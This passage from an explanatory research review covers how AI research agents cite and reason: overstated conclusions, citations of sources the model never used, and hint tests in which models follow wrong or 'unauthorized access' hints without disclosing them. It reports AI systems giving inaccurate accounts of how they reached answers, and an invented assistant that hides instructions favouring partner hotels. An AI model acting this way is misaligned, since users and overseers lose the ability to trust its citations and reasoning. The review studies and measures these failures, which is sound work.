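| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 8.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 18.8 | 52% | 4% |
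| QUEST | 9.8 | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 21.6 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 17.4 | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 39.2 | 93% | 35% |

Systems that used more documents tended to smooth more. But when Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports from the same system, those with more documents were hardly any worse, so the number of documents may not be the cause. The wording of the question seemed to matter. For instance, questions that asked which of two approaches was more promising encouraged the agents to choose one and drop the qualifications.

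A simpler explanation is that the agents hadn't read what they cited. Luna opened only 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the pages it cited. For the pages it didn't open, Luna relied on search snippets, which were typically under 600 characters long. A snippet is likely to contain a study's main finding but not the paragraph about where that finding doesn't hold.

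Singha Roy and colleagues tested this explanation by having both models write their reports again. In some versions they supplied the full text of the cited documents, and in others they added instructions to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| Version | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
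| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

Each change helped somewhat on its own, and together they removed more than half of the serious smoothing. Not reading the full text therefore seems to be only part of the problem, because the models still overstated many conclusions when they were given it.

The rewritten reports were longer but not necessarily vaguer. One original report, on how an AI system can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, said that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although some of the documents it cited described frozen protection that worked. The new version kept the advice to protect old knowledge and listed both kinds of protection as options.

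### How far to trust a model as the judge

All of these results except the EBU study's depend on a model judge, a language model that scores the output of other models. People can't realistically check 98,020 claims by hand, so the alternative is usually a much smaller study. The judges' accuracy seems to depend on what they have to decide.

Automated judges are most reliable when the question is whether a page contains a particular fact. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, the model Xu and colleagues used, agreed with people on 98% of the labels they checked. HallOumi's agreement rate was 81%, and 16 of its 19 disagreements were over statements that people accepted and it marked as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report a rate of agreement. We therefore can't tell whether their figures of 39% to 77% are too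 low, as HallOumi's was, or by how much.

High agreement also leaves some errors undetected. Xu and colleagues' annotators looked at the pages the judge had matched to a claim, so they could have missed any relevant page that the judge missed. For HallOumi, two people each checked a different set of statements, so there is no way to tell how often they would have agreed with each other.

Judging overstatement is harder, even for people. Two researchers on the smoothing study scored the same 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. Their scores were identical for 58% of the conclusions and within one point of each other for 96%. GPT-5 matched the first researcher about as often as the second researcher did, which is probably the best we can expect. Two other models did much worse.

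| Judge | Same score as the first researcher | Average for Luna | Average for DR Tulu | Average for Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | – | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

A different judge could easily have changed the main result. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Luna's average is 2.88, almost as bad as the 3.04 that GPT-5 gave Gemini Deep Research. Even GPT-5 seems to flag too many conclusions. Of those it scored 3 or more, the first researcher scored only 62% that high.

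Bias toward OpenAI's models is unlikely to be the main reason for Gemini Deep Research's poor result. GPT-5 and Luna both come from OpenAI, and GPT-5 rated Luna more favorably than the researcher did and the other two systems less favorably, as a biased judge would. But Google's and Anthropic's judges found an even larger gap between Luna and Gemini than GPT-5 did.

The researcher and all three judges ranked the systems in the same order, so a comparison between systems using one judge and one set of rules is more trustworthy than any single percentage. A different judge would probably still find that Gemini Deep Research overstates more than Luna, but probably wouldn't reproduce the 93% figure.

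## Sources the model cites but did not use

A model can answer from memory and then cite a page that fits, which is called post-rationalization. The answer and the page look the same as they would if the model had used the page, so even a perfect judge of whether the page supports the answer couldn't tell the difference. To find out whether the model used the page, someone has to change the documents, or the numbers inside the model, and see what happens to the answer.

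Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. But Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the answer, which is a failure of support that anyone can spot by opening the page.

### Planting words in the wrong page

If a citation reflects what the model used, adding a few stray words to some other page shouldn't move it, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues built an experiment on this idea:

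1. Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere designed for answering from documents, receives a question and five Wikipedia passages. It writes an answer with citations.
2. The researchers take a cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its context.
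4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

When the researchers planted the phrase in a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of answers in which the phrase reappeared.

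Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. They required Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to give exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. The researchers then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its context.

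A model might have cited the altered passage anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate at which it does so when nobody has planted anything:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

On Natural Questions, a collection of questions from real users, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims. Without the planted words, it cited the passage for none of them, so the attributable rate is 14.0%. The zero follows from the design, because the researchers had chosen a passage that the original answer didn't cite for that claim. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, which produces the same answer because the software always picks the most likely token.

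The control matters more when the answer already cites the passage elsewhere. After planting, the model cited such passages in 58 of 69 cases (84%), but this doesn't show that planting caused the citations, because the researchers had selected all 69 for being cited without it. When they counted only citations on the sentence that the planted words came from, the rate attributable to planting was 13%. Wallat and colleagues describe looking for citations on the planted phrase itself, so their 55% may not have this problem.

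Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The table gives the attributable rates for passages that each model had in its context but hadn't cited for the claim. The first three sets of questions use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses ordinary web pages.

| Questions | Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
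|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the Qwen model's rate on Wikipedia questions at roughly one in seven. Pooling the three sets gives 145 of 1,123, or closer to one in eight.

Training on correct answers made no clear difference. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller improvement. R-Search did worse than the Qwen model on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. These results are not very surprising, because an agent that gives the right answer and cites the wrong page still earns the full reward for its answer. The agents had learned to run their own searches, but the experiment gave them five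 fixed passages, so they might behave differently in normal use.

A developer could reward a model directly for its citations. *SelfCite* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer citing text whose removal makes the model less likely to generate the statement it supports.

The 14% is far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage. The models differ, but the citation format may matter too. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it can cite the altered passage and keep the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan allow only one citation per sentence, so the model fails only if it replaces the original citation, which is presumably less likely.

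### Citations that move and sources that go unused

The planting experiment shows how often a few copied words can move a citation. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the model cited a source it hadn't used, which seems right for the cartoon. But the experiment doesn't settle whether the model used the article on Heath Ledger, which it originally cited. The model may have taken the actor's name from that article and then chosen a citation separately, by looking for similar words. In that case, planting words could move the citation even though the answer came from the article.

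Conversely, a model may answer from memory, cite the article because it is the closest match, and keep citing it regardless of what anyone plants elsewhere. So the share of ordinary citations that the model didn't use could be higher or lower than 14%.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more innocent explanation, that citing the cartoon summary could count as following instructions. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the summary contained the planted words "Heath Ledger plays the". Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked the cases by hand to see how often this applies.

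Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test something closer to ordinary citations by changing facts in the passages. They find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask again. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. When the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it still gave the correct date, 1037, and cited two of the passages.

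Six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters relied more on memory than on the passages for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims from the passages.

These rates depend on how far the new date is from the true one. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory instead of the passage 4.6% of the time when the date moved by two to five years, and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a date that is two centuries off is arguably good judgment, so Abbas and colleagues consider the small changes the best guide. On those, the rate for the 14-billion-parameter model was 8.5%. The method is also easy to get wrong. In their first attempt, they forgot to change the dates in the passages'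 titles, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rate came out at 18.7% instead of 8.2%.

Even the corrected figures show only which source the model follows when its memory and the page disagree. With no passages at all, Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of 425 values from memory. With altered passages, it followed the passages for 191 of those 220. In normal use, the page and the memory would have agreed, and either could have produced the answer. Memory overrode the page for 5% to 16% of claims, depending on the size of the change, but for about half of claims the model could have answered without the page. The share of ordinary citations that go unused could be anywhere between these figures, or the question may have no definite answer when both sources were sufficient.

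Apart from Command R+, all of these models are small, and none is a current commercial assistant. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, offer some evidence from GPT-5.4. They saved the model's searches, rewrote one of the retrieved pages, and had the model write the final answer again. Answers cited the page about 2.7 times when it was in plain paragraphs, and 0.50 more times on average when the same facts were presented with headings and lists. It's unclear whether the layout affected the chance of the page being cited at all.

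So presentation can affect citations in a larger model too, although the two versions also differed somewhat in wording. The experiment measured only visible citations, so GPT-5.4 may have relied on both versions equally. Chance also affects citations. When the researchers regenerated some of the answers without changing anything, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite the page came out differently.

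### Looking for the decision inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss examined what inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, determines whether it adds a citation. They used activation patching, which copies some of the numbers a model computes on one prompt into its computation on another.

In one example, the model is answering a prompt about the capital of Uganda and has reached "Kampala". The next token could be "[", which starts a citation, or a full stop. The researchers run the model once with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form, such as "Vienna is the capital of Austria". The bracket is more likely than the full stop with the relevant document, and less likely with the unrelated one. They then repeat the unrelated run but replace one component's output with its output from the relevant run.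 If the bracket becomes more likely, that component carries information that matters for citing.

The score for a component is:

score = (patched − unrelated) ÷ (relevant − unrelated)

Each term is the raw score the model gives "[" minus the raw score it gives the full stop. Suppose this difference is +4 with the relevant document, −2 with the unrelated one, and +1 after the patch. The patch's score is then (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.5, so the patch closed half the gap between −2 and +4.

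The question is identical in both runs, but patching the model's internal numbers at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Early in its computation, the model seems to detect that the name in the question also appears in the document, and this signal then influences whether it cites. The signal passes through many components. Disrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single head could restore it.

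The numbers at the word "Kampala" weren't among the most important for whether the model cited the document, though one might expect them to be decisive if it cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. When the researchers amplified the relevant components by 20%, they restored over 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly omitted, with hardly any effect on whether its answers were correct.

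Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a shallow name-matching process can produce the citation while the model works out the answer separately. The planting experiments fit this conclusion, but Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show how separate the two processes are. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single document.

The choice of documents may make the matching look shallower than it is. The relevant and unrelated documents stated the same type of fact, so they differed mainly in the names. Any sensible way of deciding whether to cite would have to compare those names. A document such as "Uganda borders Lake Victoria", which has the right name but doesn't give the capital, would better test whether the model checks anything else.

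### Deleting parts of the context

A removal test deletes part of the context and measures how much less likely the answer becomes:

drop = log p(answer | full context) − log p(answer | context without the deleted part)

Suppose a model reads three sentences about an invented museum: it opened in 1974, it has a collection of drums, and entry is free. Someone asks when it opened, and the model answers "1974".

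| Context | Probability of "1974" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 90% | – |
| Without the opening date | 1% | 4.50 |
| Without the drums | 88% | 0.02 |
| Without the free entry | 90% | 0 |

The answer clearly depends on the sentence with the date. In a longer context, deleting each sentence in turn takes many runs of the model. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs fewer runs. Each run deletes about half of the sentences at random and records the probability of the original answer. A simple statistical model then gives each sentence a weight, so that the weights of the sentences left in the context together predict how likely the answer is. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context with 98 sentences, because most statements depend on only a few of them.

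When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. It can also find a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting evidence would miss.

Repetition is a problem, as it was with training documents, because if two pages give the museum's opening date, deleting just one changes almost nothing. ContextCite does better because its random deletions sometimes remove both. In the simplest case, where any one copy is enough for the answer, each of two copies gets half the weight of a single copy. With ten copies, each gets 1/512 of that weight, and 32 runs would probably never remove all ten at once. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to have trouble in such cases.

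Deleting a source to test whether the model used it can also miss indirect use. Suppose a model takes a birth year from a source in its context, writes "He was born in 1990", and continues "He is 34 years old". The age follows from the model's own previous sentence, so deleting that source might have little effect on the age.

Deletion tests are even harder to interpret when the model already knows the fact. If it knows Uganda's capital, deleting the document that names the city barely changes its answer, so the document gets a low score even though it supports the answer. The same model might answer "Jinja" if someone edited the document to name that city. Together, these results would suggest that the model didn't need the document but would follow it if the document contradicted what it knew.

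Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could distinguish claims where the model had followed its memory from claims where it had followed the altered passages. Given one of each, ContextCite ranked them correctly 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. With only 35 claims that followed memory, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 61%.

Their own detector compares the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. It ranked such pairs correctly about 79% of the time on average across the six models. Even at its best, no more than 45% of the claims it flagged had come from memory, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. It mainly detects whether the model knew the fact, not whether the model used that knowledge. These methods also need the model's exact probabilities, which companies don't provide for their leading models.

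### Whether use matters when the source supports the claim

Some researchers accept citations that the model never used. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compare systems that write citations along with the answer and systems that add them afterwards. They treat both as reasonable designs and judge them by how many claims have citations and whether the citations are correct. Wallat and colleagues, by contrast, consider citations found by searching after the answer is written unfaithful by design, however well they support the answer.

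Worledge and colleagues think the purpose of a citation determines whether the model must have used the source. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a document needs sources showing that the draft complies with local law, and the model need not have seen those sources. But if the lawyer wants to know which documents the draft borrows from, the sources must be ones that influenced the model.

According to Abbas and colleagues, a passage that agrees with a claim but wasn't its source lacks "confirmatory power". This seems wrong for a single claim. If a friend says the train leaves at 9:15, the timetable confirms it equally well whether she just read the time there or remembered it from last week.

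A model that answers from memory may cite whichever page agrees with it and ignore the others. Requiring it to cite only pages it relied on wouldn't remove this risk. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the pages, and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Luna's answer may have come from memory or from the search results, but it would have misled the user equally either way. Even with proof that Luna had relied on the old article, the user would have needed a more recent page to correct the mistake.

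Faithfulness matters more to someone who has to rely on claims that nobody will check. But suppose a law firm checks a random 200 of the 10,000 cited claims its assistant produced last year, and the sources support all of them. By ordinary sampling, the firm can be about 95% confident that no more than 1.5% of the 10,000 lack support, even without knowing how the model produced them.

But the sample is weak evidence about claims made under different conditions, such as after a change in the law. The model's memory may then conflict with the firm's documents, so it matters which one the model relies on. Walters and colleagues looked at facts that had changed after the models' training ended. The cited page contradicted the model's answer in only 6 of 694 citations when the answer was up to date, but in 27 of 33 when it was outdated. Anyone who opened one of those 27 pages could have seen the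 error, but a firm that had stopped checking because last year's sample was perfect would not have opened them.

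## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Many models write reasoning text before they answer, but this text doesn't prove that the model used a source. The model predicts reasoning text in the same way as it predicts a citation, so it could write "the document gives Kampala as the capital" and then answer "Kampala" while relying on its parameters rather than the document.

People who trust a model's written reasoning may be assuming that it caused the answer, that it mentions everything that affected the answer, or that it helps a reader predict or catch mistakes.

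A customer asks the travel assistant for the cheapest hotel in Kampala for three nights. The assistant has hidden instructions to favor partner hotels. In its written reasoning, it compares two partner hotels, multiplies each nightly price by three, and picks the lower total. Those calculations may well have caused the choice, but the text leaves out the instruction that kept other hotels out of the comparison. The text is still useful, because a customer could spot a multiplication error or ask why there were only two hotels.

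*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning text, or "chain of thought" (CoT), 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### Editing the text to see whether the answer changes

Suppose someone asks a model how many pamphlets are in three boxes of 40 and two boxes of 25. The model writes that 3 × 40 is 120 and 2 × 25 is 50, then answers 170. To test whether the answer depends on the written numbers, a researcher can change 120 to 130 and have the model continue from there. If it now answers 180, the written number affected the answer. If it still answers 170, it may have computed the total without using the text, or it may have corrected the planted mistake without writing the correction down.

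Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran tests like this for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting off the end of the reasoning text or inserting mistakes. According to *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, the edits caused large drops in accuracy on hard questions, especially when the mistake came early. On easy questions, accuracy hardly changed even when the researchers deleted all of the reasoning text.

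So whether reasoning text causes the answer depends on the question as well as the model, which makes the scores hard to compare. Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning text more than both smaller and larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines that result. As its title suggests, a low score may show only that the questions were easy enough for the model to answer without reasoning text.

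*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a test that compares two routes to an answer. The researchers give a model arithmetic problems with a hint about the answer. They then change the hinted number either in the question or in the reasoning text, and measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift:

score = (shift from editing the text − shift from editing the question) ÷ (sum of the two shifts)

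If editing the reasoning text causes a shift of 0.6 and editing the question causes a shift of 0.2, the score is 0.5, so the answer depends mostly on the reasoning text. A negative score means it depends mostly on the question. Three quarters of the hints in training were correct, so a model could get about that share of the answers right by copying them. The score became increasingly negative as ordinary training went on. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but more and more of the answer came directly from the hint.

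### The hint test

Editing the text can't reveal an influence that the text leaves out. As the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, Turpin and colleagues looked for such influences in 2023 by comparing similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as a mention of the answer an expert supposedly favored. The feature changed the models' answers, but their reasoning text rarely mentioned it.

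The best-known version of this test is from April 2025, when Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. The researchers add a hint that points to a different option, and the model answers again.
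3. They keep the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. A model judge reads the reasoning text and decides whether it mentions the hint as a reason for the answer.

The disclosure rate is the share of these cases that pass the last step. There were six kinds of hint, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one.

| Hint | How it points to option A |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | The user, or a Stanford professor, thinks the answer is A |
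| Consistency | The conversation makes it look as if the model has already answered A |
| Visual pattern | A black square marks the right option in several worked examples, and option A in the real question |
| Metadata | Tags around the question include a field that gives the answer as A |
| Grading code | A snippet of code accepts only A as correct |
| Unauthorized access | A message tells the model that it has gained unauthorized access to the system and that the answer is A |

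The disclosure rate averaged 25% for Claude and 39% for R1 across the hints. For hints like the one about unauthorized access, it was 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training Claude on hard math and coding problems raised its disclosure rate at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

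Some answers would have switched to the hinted option anyway, and in those cases there is no influence to disclose. Chen and colleagues estimate how many by assuming that chance switches land equally often on every option except the original one:

chance switches = switches to options that are neither original nor hinted ÷ number of such options

corrected disclosure rate = disclosures ÷ (switches to the hinted option − chance switches)

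Suppose that out of 1,000 questions with four options, 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to one of the two remaining options. The remaining options average 20 switches each, so about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were probably due to chance. If the reasoning text discloses the hint in 45 of the 200 cases, the disclosure rate is 45 ÷ 180, or 25%. Without the correction for chance, it would be 22.5%.

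The assumption of equal chances is doubtful, as METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) points out. If a model has ruled out two of the four options, a random change of answer can only go to the one other option left, which may be the hinted one. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second version had included a correct hint, the test could have counted all 16 as undisclosed uses of the hint. METR let the model pick randomly between likely tokens, but Anthropic had turned this off in the original test, so the problem was probably smaller there.

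*CRoS* (2026) avoids most of this by using only wrong hints, and only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. The questions are also open-ended, so a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

### Whether leaving out the hint makes the text false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test measures whether reasoning text is complete, and that people misread it as measuring whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Any readable text must leave out most of the computation. The hint might still have affected the answer through a text that doesn't mention it.

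To check this, researchers ran questions with and without a hint from a Stanford professor, then combined the question from one run with the reasoning text from the other. As an invented example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when both the question and the text come from the run without the hint. If adding the hint to the question while keeping the same text raises the probability to 30%, the hint's direct effect is 20 percentage points. If leaving the hint out of the question but using the text from the hinted run raises the probability from 10% to 45%, the effect through the text is 35 points.

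In the three small models tested, the effect through the text was above zero on all three question sets, even though the texts apparently didn't mention the professor. For some combinations of model and question set, it was larger than the direct effect.

This is good evidence that reasoning text can cause an answer without mentioning what shaped the text. That's less reassuring for readers, because if a professor's opinion changes the model's argument, and the argument then changes the answer, they see what looks like an independent case for option B.

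Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many versions of each reasoning text. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 versions mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take such increases as a sign that the shorter text was merely incomplete. But if each version had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 versions would be 89%, and a user normally reads just one. For the metadata and black-square hints, writing more versions made little difference in the small models.

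Their model judge also missed more than two thirds of the mentions that people found, so they repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words. Their conclusions held.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave out the hint because sentences in reasoning text generally help the model work toward an answer, and mentioning the hint may not help with that.

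### Higher rates and different judges

Later tests found much more disclosure. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with public parameters 498 questions with wrong hints. Models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times because of the five kinds of hint that added text to the question, and their reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It was 79.4% when the hint was an answer described as obtained through unauthorized access, but only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before.

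R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the version of R1 may have changed, and his judge probably had a looser standard for disclosure. Chua and Evans had found a 59% rate for R1 in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, using cues such as a professor's opinion.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The first method searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then gave the cases without a match to a panel of three model judges. The third had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the answer depended on the hint.

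| Method | All 12 models | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases only | 74.4% | 91.6% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Phrases, then a panel | 82.6% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

Qwen ranks first of the 12 models by the panel method but seventh by Claude's judgment, while OLMo moves from ninth to third. The methods disagreed most about professors. In 883 cases, the panel method counted a mention of the professor as disclosure and Claude didn't, while the opposite happened only twice. It's debatable whether a model discloses an expert's influence when it mentions the expert's opinion but then presents its own argument as the reason for the answer.

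The final answers disclosed much less than the reasoning texts. Using keywords such as "professor" and "unauthorized", Young found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, averaged across the models. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, breaks down a slightly larger set of 10,506 cases:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
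| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the keywords appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the final answers.

Young suggests in *Lie to Me* that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it in their answers. There are more mundane explanations. The reasoning texts were long, with medians between roughly 800 and 3,800 tokens, so a keyword had many chances to appear, and some of the keywords, such as "source" and "evaluation", are ordinary words. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to include an explanation. Whatever the reason, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the mentions.

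Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings essentially not at all. By the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic no longer considered the test workable. But in a further replication in 2026, all thirty models tested, including ten from Anthropic, ten from OpenAI and four from Google, still followed wrong hints some of the time. The newer Claude models did so less than those in the original study.

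All thirty models also disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some models given right hints had probably solved the question themselves on their second attempt. Leaving out questions that a model got right at least once in five tries without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. The figures for right hints are uncertain because for most models they rest on a few dozen questions. But the direction of the gap makes sense, because it is easier to write a sound argument without mentioning the hint when the answer is right. The gap is also mildly good news, because a hidden influence does more harm when it leads to a wrong answer.

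The replication did not reproduce the original results for R1, which followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had found. R1's disclosure rate was also far higher than 39% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, but close to 39% with Claude 3 Opus, a much older model. AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and the researcher in charge was about 85% confident that all the basic conclusions were correct.

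One case on which the two judges disagreed is a medical question about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin. The hint was a snippet of grading code that marked option B, asking a court to appoint a guardian, as correct. R1's reasoning text mentioned the code several times but kept arguing for option C, which respects her refusal, and ended by choosing it. R1 then answered B, giving legal and ethical reasons without mentioning the code. Claude Opus 4.8 counted the reasoning text as disclosing the hint, but Claude 3 Opus did not. Both verdicts are defensible. A user who saw only the final answer would have read a confident argument for B without learning about the code or the long argument for C.

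### Problems that need written working

In most of these tests, the hint gives the answer, so the model can use it without writing anything. METR argues that this makes the results look worse than they should. It compares reasoning text to scratch paper. A model may not need the paper for an easy problem, but if the problem is too hard to solve without it, the model has to write its working there in some form.

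METR tested this with 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of them gave the answer as the number of characters in a line of dummy text plus 4,002. METR first measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing out any reasoning. It then attached the clues to math problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were often large whole numbers, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

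In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard for the model to use without reasoning text. METR found only three of these runs in which the text might have left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

That standard is lenient. In METR's made-up example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The text passes because it includes the steps, even though its account of where they came from is false. This standard makes sense for METR, which wants to know whether developers can detect what a model is doing. But a user who asks where an answer came from is asking about the part the model got wrong.

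METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a clue, showing it the math problem, the reasoning text and the answer, but not the clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without one. Even with this accuracy, false alarms would be a problem if clue use were rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, o3 would flag about 99 of them along with 376 answers that didn't.

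The results are also less varied than one might expect from 21,272 runs, because METR used the same clues with many problems. METR also needed an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues, since without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested the claim that models mostly stop using hints without disclosing them when the hints require computation. With simple hints, 11 models chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer with no hint. With hints that required a calculation, the difference was at most about 5 points. When models did follow these harder hints, they wrote out the calculation. Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that the models may have ignored many of the hints because they couldn't work them out,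 and those cases wouldn't show whether models disclose the hints they use.

Which problems are hard also depends on the model. Without writing out any reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could use hints that involved multiplying large numbers, while most of the other models couldn't. As models improve, fewer problems will require written reasoning. Models may still write it out, since those in this experiment usually did so even when they didn't need to, but Dhoot and Hao warn that further training could change this.

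Amii is much more pessimistic and concludes that people shouldn't rely on reasoning text even for debugging. This seems too strong for long calculations, where a wrong number in the text often causes the wrong answer. It's closer to the truth for short factual answers, because a model doesn't need written working to name the capital of Uganda or link to a page about it. METR also expects reasoning text to be unreliable for simple behavior, such as telling users what they want to hear. So METR's encouraging results apply least to the kind of answer people usually want a citation for.

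### When users see only a summary

Most users of the leading products can't read the full reasoning text. In the thirty-model replication, the newest Claude models and all the OpenAI and Google models provided only a summary, so the judge had to score that instead.

A summary of the model's reasoning can't have caused the answer, because the answer followed the original reasoning text. Editing the summary and asking the model to continue would test a different text. So the evidence that reasoning text matters for hard problems doesn't apply to the summary, which may leave out the step that mattered.

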